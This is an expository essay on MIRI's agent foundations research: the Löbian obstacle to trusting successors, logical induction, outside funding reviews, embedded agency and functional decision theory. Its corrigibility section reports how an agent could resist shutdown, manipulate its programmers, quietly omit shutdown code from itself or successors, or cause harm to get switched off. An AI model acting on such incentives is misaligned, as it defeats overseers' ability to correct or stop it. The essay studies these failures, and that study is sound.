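Anyone who trusts T would accept "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. But by the theorem, a consistent T can prove this only for sentences φ that it can already prove.

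The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can represent.
2. From those two results T deduces φ.
3. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 3, this gives "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ.
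5. By steps 1 and 2, T therefore proves φ.

Suppose an agent takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can easily prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then T proves "*b* is safe". To conclude that the successor is safe, it also needs to prove "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" for every *b* the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can also prove safe. The agent would therefore have to find a safety proof for each of these actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

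The programmers might add an axiom to T stating that everything T proves, including with the new axiom, is true. T then proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that was too cautious to build its equal under the original T can now prove that any action is safe. With or without the axiom, the successor may be perfectly safe, but the agent has no consistent way to prove it.

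A theory can, however, consistently include an axiom that whatever a weaker theory proves is true. Let T₁ be the original theory, T₀, plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. That last agent cannot approve any successor that relies on T₀. Starting from T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations of successors instead of three, but the sequence still ends, and each agent uses a weaker theory than its parent even if it has faster hardware.

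### Partial repairs

One repair, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified number κ, and a parent accepts its successor's conclusions with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because κ has no fixed value, the successor's theory is as strong as its parent's.

Repairs can introduce a new fault, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. If it fully trusts its successor to meet the goal, it has no need to press the button today. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor, so each agent leaves the job to the next and nobody ever presses the button. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a review of the open problems, parametric polymorphism and a construction called the Consistency Waterfall both avoid the Löbian obstacle and endless procrastination. The review treats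 neither as a complete solution, partly because Löb's theorem still limits how far an agent can trust itself as a physical process in the world.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related repair in a working theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs. Their system can pass from "φ is provable" to φ, but only if its users assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that its existence can't be proved in standard mathematics. Users must therefore trust a stronger theory than the one they began with. Extending the method to *model polymorphism*, which resembles the approach with κ, requires an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

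The obstacle also arises for agents with limited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) contains a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

Agents that reason with probabilities may escape the Löbian obstacle. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same difficulties carried over into early probabilistic logics. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* still lists the obstacle as a formal limit on self-improvement and describes probabilistic methods as a partial solution. It proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

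*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, which is the average of a numerical score for outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the paper, a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them never wants to change them. The agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose what they would have committed to before learning which situation they were in. Suppose such an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, and its success depends only on its outward behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has settled every later choice in advance, so it never has to trust a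 future self whose decisions it cannot predict.

A more realistic agent makes each choice when it comes up, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. Their simplest theorem for such agents assumes that these coordination failures never happen. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it takes for granted much of the self-trust they wanted to explain.

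### Logical induction

Probabilistic agents also need a theory of probability that works for mathematics, and the standard theory does not work there. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Standard probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit without calculating it. I. J. Good, who later named the intelligence explosion, recognised this problem in 1950.

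*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave MIRI's main answer. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Every day a slow process publishes a few more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy or sell as much as they like at those prices.

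The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to calculate each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the standard used in the older "Dutch book" argument for probability theory, which rules out beliefs that would let any trader, efficient or not, make a guaranteed profit. That standard is too strict for a reasoner that cannot see every logical consequence of its beliefs.

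Suppose the market charges 30 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at every large *n*. A trader could sell one share for each digit. About one digit in ten appears to be a 7, so the trader would receive 30 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average. Profits would grow without limit, which the definition forbids, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. If some fast method could predict the digits, traders would use it and push each price towards $1 or $0.

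The prices also have to reflect logical relationships between sentences before anyone knows which are true. Suppose one sentence states that a program outputs 0, another states that it outputs 1, and each costs 70 cents. A trader who sells both receives $1.40 and can owe at most $1, because only one can be true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts logical induction with an ordinary betting market that pays out when someone finds a proof. Logical induction values a trader's shares in every assignment of true and false that is still consistent with what has been proved. A sentence and its negation can therefore have prices that add up to $1 even if neither is provable.

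Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet their definition and that the definition implies many other properties. The prices become fully consistent in the limit. They come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can describe, often long before the reasoner could check the individual cases. A logical inductor also learns what its own current beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. It can handle self-referential sentences. For example, the price of "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents.

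This self-trust is the closest MIRI came to the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that relies on proof. But it concerns only beliefs. A logical inductor does not make decisions, so the result does not show whether an agent should build a particular successor or whether that successor will share its goals.

The algorithm is also impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged. It runs through a growing list of possible traders and searches for prices at which their combined trades earn almost nothing, which wastes a great deal of computing power. It has no method for selecting which questions are worth working on. The guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they give no assurance of a good probability for a particular conjecture by a given date. A trader may make a large finite profit, so the prices can be badly wrong for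 a million days and still satisfy the definition.

### Corrigibility

An agent that keeps its goals through every rewrite is dangerous if the goals are wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies how to build an agent that lets people correct it. In the paper, a corrigible agent accepts attempts to change it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and builds only successors that are also corrigible.

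By default, an agent that maximises expected utility judges every event, including a change to its goals, by its current goals. If it aims to maximise one quantity and learns that its programmers meant another, it still counts the correction as a loss and has a reason to prevent it.

Soares and colleagues thought two simple remedies would fail. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goals. Suppose it aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and has to find out what satisfies them. It may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. The other remedy is to penalise deception, which gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding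 a cooling element.

They then reduced the problem to a toy model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It receives its normal utility if they don't press the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if they do. The difficulty is in setting that reward.

Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. For a cost of one point of normal utility, the agent can manipulate them so that this chance falls to 10% or rises to 90%. Its expected score is then:

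| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0 | 94.1 | 54.9 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 150 | 125.0 | 104.1 | 144.9 |

In this example, the agent resists shutdown if the reward for it is too low and seeks shutdown if the reward is too high. It leaves the programmers alone only if the reward is between 97.75 and 100.25 points, and this range narrows as manipulation gets easier. Soares and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever this kind of manipulation is available. They thought a high reward could be especially dangerous, since an agent that can't reach the shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

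*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this danger is not so serious and that an AI which wants to be shut down could be fairly safe. If it gained control of its own off-button, it would press the button before doing anything worse. This is an advantage over an AI that wants to keep running. But developers who want useful work from it have to keep the button out of its reach until the work is done, and during that time it still has a reason to pressure them.

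### Why utility indifference fails

A fixed reward of 100 points would not stay right for long. If the agent won a lottery and could now achieve 200 points by continuing, it would start to resist shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to keep an AI indifferent to an event such as someone detonating explosives to destroy it. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea by adding an adjustable term *f* to the agent's utility when the programmers press the button:

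*f* = (expected normal utility if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

Whatever the agent does, it now expects the same total utility whether or not the programmers press the button. It shuts down when they press it, and it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance that they will.

The agent also won't give up any normal utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for the machinery on a building site. Leaving out the code that stops the machines on command saves effort worth one point of normal utility but makes a shutdown 1,000 points worse. The term *f* then grows by 1,001 points, which offsets the loss and adds the point saved. The agent gains one point whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the code out. It would leave a shutdown mechanism out of its own successor for the same reason. This is the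 most serious failure for self-improving systems, because the safeguard could disappear at the first rewrite.

The formula also rewards the agent for arranging to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10. The term *f* gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses the button, so the agent scores the plan at 10 points and builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that can't reach the button might instead plan to do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people will shut it down.

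Soares and colleagues thought that a better account of what an action causes might remove the incentive to build the arm. They were less hopeful about the missing safeguard. Before anyone presses the button, the indifferent agent behaves exactly like one that cares only about its normal work and assumes that nobody will press it. Such an agent would always take the extra point. It would have to sacrifice some of that work to preserve its shutdown mechanism, and nobody had a principled way to decide how much. An agent told to preserve the mechanism above all else could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

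They also had no satisfactory definition of shutting down. An AI in charge of a building site could endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling all the heavy machinery. If it had to take down what it had already built, parts of the AI would need to keep running for hours or days after someone pressed the button.

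## Outside reviews of MIRI's mathematical research

Few people outside MIRI had both the mathematical skill and the interest in AI safety to judge its work. The most thorough attempts came from charity evaluators who had to decide whether to recommend MIRI to donors. They started in 2012, when the institute had proved very little.

### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised against donating to the institute and raised three main objections to its plans.

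Karnofsky doubted that a proof could make a superintelligence safe. Even if the institute built an AI whose goals it had proved to be "Friendly", and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the argument, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He cited a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove that a scheme is secure and others then find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security. Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such failures, whereas the institute would be relying entirely on an untested theory.

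He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An *agent* makes the same sort of calculation and then carries out the best action itself. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool to be much safer than an agent, and useful enough to make any earlier theory of Friendly AI redundant.

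His remaining objection was that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements, publishing little for its size, and losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered in clear writing.

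Yudkowsky replied that displaying a tool's answer is much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its reason for the move was a search through billions of positions. A superhuman tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check unaided that the protein would fold as predicted. If programmers made the tool prefer plans that people find convincing, it would have a reason to manipulate them. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software already acts without human approval, from fuel controls in cars to programs that trade shares within microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. He conceded that a tool that never modified itself would need less of the institute's mathematics of self-reference, but he thought most of the other problems would remain.

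*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of tool AI to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Each side turned out to be partly right. The first widely used language models only wrote text for a person to read, much as Karnofsky had imagined, so very capable AI did not have to start out as an agent. But developers then let the same models run commands and carry out long tasks, because agents are more useful.

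### The 2016 review

By 2016 MIRI had theorems that outsiders could assess. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell and was now led by Karnofsky, asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since a grant would mostly pay for more recruits. Four of the results concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that take too much computation to check. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem prover, which can reason about its own proofs.

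Open Philanthropy used Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei as technical advisers. (Olah and Amodei later helped to found Anthropic.) It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, although its paper-by-paper account adds up to only seven outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare conclusions.

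Open Philanthropy asked the two sets of reviewers different questions. It asked the outsiders whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. It did not ask them about AI risk. It asked its advisers how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and how much additional results of the same kind would help with AI risk.

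Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the finished papers. The theorem prover got the most favourable reviews. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results "an important milestone" towards analysing systems that partly understand themselves. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any program that updates itself, and they seemed not to have built the proof checker such a program would need.

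The paper "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for assigning probabilities that eventually become consistent with the logical relationships between mathematical claims. One outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to care about the properties they established. The method's running time grows doubly exponentially, and a user who stops the calculation early probably cannot tell how close it is to its final answer. One of the advisers raised the same problem as a safety concern. The guarantee covers only the probabilities the system eventually assigns, so a system could satisfy it and still treat an unproved claim as certain when it had to act.

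The reviewers most harshly criticized "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", which concerns predicting the results of calculations that take longer and longer to finish. One outsider found several gaps in the main proof but suspected that MIRI could repair them, and MIRI later published clarifications. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

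Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem prover as a notable exception. It said the five results together were comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

More damagingly, most of the advisers did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to *transformative AI* within 20 years. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One adviser expected future systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it was useful. Another expected developers to train systems to reason well and then find out by experiment how reliable they were.

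Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead recommended $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, "despite our strong reservations". One reason it still recommended a grant was that it doubted its own verdict, because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted more people and more varied approaches in a very small field, and it credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001. But it complained that MIRI had little machine learning experience and that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

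### MIRI's reply and the choice of papers

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), by then MIRI's executive director, accepted many of the criticisms. He did not expect advanced AI to be logic-based either. He used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out every consequence of what it knows. He argued that real systems would use rules of thumb, but if those rules approximate a method that fails, the approximation will probably fail too.

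Soares thought he differed from the advisers mainly in being more pessimistic about aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy against judging safety research by the difficulty of its proofs. He expected a technique that worked in practice to have a simple core, about three paragraphs long, that reviewers would believe they could have thought of themselves. He wrote that most progress consisted of stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved. His example was Armstrong's proposal for utility indifference, which failed but showed later researchers what they had to fix. This fairly describes how the work on shutdown buttons developed, but judging research this way makes failure hard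 to recognise from outside, because good and bad research programmes can both produce a run of unimpressive papers.

Soares had also sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the outside reviewers would think:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outsider was much impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outsiders were critical |
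| "Optimal Predictors" (an unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, among outsiders and advisers |
| Theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | The one outsider was strongly favourable |

He was broadly right that the reception would be lukewarm, but he gave the best-received paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect, and one reviewer would not accept its proof as written. The forecasts show that MIRI knew how these papers would look to outsiders, but they don't help much in deciding whether the outsiders were wrong, since someone who thought the papers were weak would have made similar forecasts.

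The two sides also disagreed about whether the papers were a fair sample. Soares counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result. The first gave a way to respect logical relationships between claims, and the second gave a way to learn statistical patterns. Neither algorithm was interesting by itself, but the obvious methods for the two tasks conflicted, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction. He had proposed filling the fifth place with "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which concerns how agents can learn to predict other equally capable agents. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other selection criteria.

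Logical induction was among the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. The review therefore probably underrated MIRI's mathematics. The choice of papers had much less effect on the verdict about relevance, which also drew on Dewey's study of the whole agenda. But the four advisers behind that verdict all either came from machine learning or favoured machine-learning approaches to alignment, so they may have shared blind spots.

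### Dewey's analysis of highly reliable agent design

Open Philanthropy did not explain its doubts about the research's relevance in detail in 2016. The following year, Dewey set out his own doubts about "highly reliable agent design", Soares and Fallenstein's name for the largest part of their agenda.

Dewey found it hard to get a clear statement of the case for this research, even after many conversations with MIRI. In the best version he could construct, people may be unable to correct some AI systems once those systems become capable enough. Designers without a satisfactory account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should understand reasoning first. Dewey thought the argument's strength was its resemblance to the case for basic science, which has often been useful in ways nobody could predict.

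Soares broadly accepted this summary but thought it exaggerated the danger of minor mistakes. He worried about choices that look small early and are very hard to undo later. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security holes. Soares expected most serious flaws in an advanced AI either to stop it from working or to be obvious to its developers, who might still be unable to fix them in time.

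Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. His main doubt was whether better ones would apply to real systems. The closest precedent was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer can run exactly. Dewey knew of no case where anyone had used such a complete description to predict or fix a problem in a working AI system. Soares replied that the right comparison was with the theories of Turing, Shannon and Bayes, which engineers use all the time without treating them as blueprints. That is a reasonable hope for a theory like logical induction, but it is a weaker claim than saying that people need such a theory to build safe AI.

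Dewey also doubted the research because few AI researchers supported it, while MIRI's work on value specification and corrigibility had attracted much more interest. As a counterexample to his own argument, he cited MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a real advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

He put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to provide much of the same help. His preferred alternative, based largely on Christiano's ideas, was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people when unsure. Christiano argued that such a system would not need a perfect model of human preferences. Even a rough model would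 show that people do not want the system to kill them and do want it to ask before doing anything drastic, and their answers could correct the model's remaining errors.

In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. It also had to compete with AI systems that use powerful methods their overseers do not understand. Christiano answered that his proposals were more concrete than MIRI's and so easier to criticise, and that MIRI would run into many of the same problems.

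Dewey still supported the research at roughly its existing scale, because hardly anyone else would pay for it and he thought a 10% chance of its being very useful was worth some money.

### The 2017 grant

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. One sceptic had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the last. The sceptic lost, and the $1,000 went to MIRI.

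Open Philanthropy increased its funding mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. It had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

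After weighing its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research. It concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from everything else in the field. A grant made on that basis is consistent with Dewey's 10% estimate.

### The criticisms after 2017

Critics of MIRI often conflate three complaints: that its mathematics is weak, that it does not apply to the AI systems people build, and that there is too little time to finish it. Later events bear on each differently.

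The complaint about quality is the weakest. It was fair when applied to "Asymptotic Convergence", but the reviews of the theorem prover and logical induction show that MIRI could produce work that specialists admired. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because some might help people build more powerful AI. Outsiders could then no longer review the institute's main new projects as they had reviewed its earlier work in 2016.

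Those projects, which MIRI started in 2017, included a search for AI foundations that would be easier to understand and align than deep learning. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the effort had largely failed and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. The failure did not concern the agenda that Open Philanthropy had reviewed, which other MIRI researchers continued to pursue. But it does count against Soares's 2016 hope that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

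The complaint about applicability has held up well. Deep learning produced today's most capable systems, and developers train them partly on human demonstrations and ratings, which is much closer to Dewey's preferred approach than to MIRI's. The ratings mostly cover a system's answers and not every step of its reasoning, so the success of this training does not show that it will keep a superintelligence aligned. Karnofsky's forecast that the question of Friendly goals would become irrelevant did not come true. AI companies now employ alignment teams, though they do not build their systems on MIRI's theorems.

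*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes MIRI's later agenda on agents that are part of the world they reason about as "highly speculative", because the agenda requires breakthroughs on old conceptual puzzles before it can reduce any risk. The paper does use other MIRI work, Armstrong's indifference methods, in its safety mechanism, which lets people switch an agent off or change its goals.

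How much a theory's inapplicability matters depends on its purpose. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four possible benefits: unplanned side benefits, clearer concepts, a precise specification for building an AI, and predictions of how an AI will behave. Deep learning largely rules out the specification, since developers do not write down how a neural network should reason. It does much less to weaken the hope of clearer concepts. A researcher can learn from the shutdown problem that an agent may have reasons to press its own off-button, even if no one ever builds an agent with an explicit utility function.

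The complaint about time is separate, because a theory could apply and still arrive too late. The advisers' 20-year period ends in 2036. Halfway through, deep-learning systems already write most of Anthropic's code, so the scenario in which the advisers thought MIRI's work least likely to help has become much more plausible. MIRI's leaders now take a similar view of the timing. In January 2024 the institute announced that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough and made policy its priority. Open Philanthropy's advisers responded to the prospect of rapid progress by favouring research on the systems people were building, whereas MIRI now wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful ones.

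## How MIRI's theory has been extended and disputed since 2017

MIRI kept most of its new results private after 2018, but research on agent foundations continued in public. MIRI researchers restated the 2014 problems around the single idea that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Researchers at Google, universities and small nonprofits have since tried other mathematics on the same problems. Academic philosophers have disputed MIRI's theory of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice.

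### Agents that are part of their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her brain is too small to hold a full model of that world, and she can alter her brain because it is made of the same material as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant call her situation *embedded agency*.

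AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer program can reproduce AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain it, which makes it a poor model of a system that improves itself.

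Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct repair to AIXI, which is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. They proved that this agent can fail to learn an environment that only repeats each action back to it. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores learning in deterministic environments.

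Self-knowledge can also make a program choose wrongly in a trivial case. Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about how much it would get from each choice, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that taking the $5 would get it more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

1. If P has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
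2. "I take the $10" is then false. In logic a false statement implies anything, so P is true.
3. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.

Given enough time to search, the program takes the $5, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

Demski and Garrabrant's survey also covers models of the world that fit inside the agent, trust in smarter successors, and conflict among an agent's own parts. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might start a subprocess that only makes money. The subprocess might then propose plans that make more money by destroying the world.

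Recent work has extended the problem of successors. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a system that improves its score on an imperfect measure can get worse at what its designers wanted without changing its goals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes that a self-improving AI needs an accurate model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications.

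### Functional decision theory

Philosophers who study rational choice mostly defend one of two rules. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best effects, while under evidential decision theory they should choose the act they would most like to learn they had performed. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third rule, under which an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure and ask which output would have the best results, including any that come about because other people accurately predict that output.

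Their clearest case is Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1 million.

| What the traveller would do in the city | Chance of a lift | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
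| Pay | 99% | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | −$990,000 |

Once she is in the city, paying has no good effects, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news, so a follower of either older rule would refuse. She knows this in advance, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her behind. A follower of functional decision theory pays because she reasons that the driver was predicting the same procedure she is now using.

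Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection *subjunctive dependence*. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Subjunctive dependence is different from mere correlation. If a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer, giving up smoking would be evidence that a person didn't have the lesion, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. A follower of functional decision theory would smoke in this case, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's decision.

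To weigh an option she will reject, the agent has to imagine that a mathematical procedure gives an output it doesn't give. This is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares had no satisfactory account of such reasoning and called this gap the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. The same gap explains why the program that takes the $5 goes wrong.

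### Objections from philosophers

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed MIRI's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. His *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. A follower of the theory refuses, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thought this was insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed, but admitted that he couldn't prove his view from neutral premises.

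In Schwarz's second case, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If followers of the theory chose not to have children, the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have a child. A reader replied that an unbroken line of ancestors who all reasoned this way is impossible. Schwarz answered that he only needed the father's reasoning to be probable, and that he saw no sense in which followers of the theory did better here, even on average.

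Schwarz also argued that if a mathematical falsehood implies everything, then imagining a different output implies every possible result. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and either cares about other people or is proud enough to refuse blackmail.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, used a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated your choice and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She left a note saying she expected you to take Right, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends Left. MacAskill objected that when you know the outcome of each option, you should take the better one.

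Demski replied that a policy should be judged by how well it does on average, before anyone knows which situation will arise. People who would take Left even after seeing a bomb almost always find no bomb and pay nothing, while those who would take Right almost always pay $100. By this standard, Left is better unless survival is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Another reader pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb and took Left, anyone who sees a real bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and can take Right without affecting the prediction.

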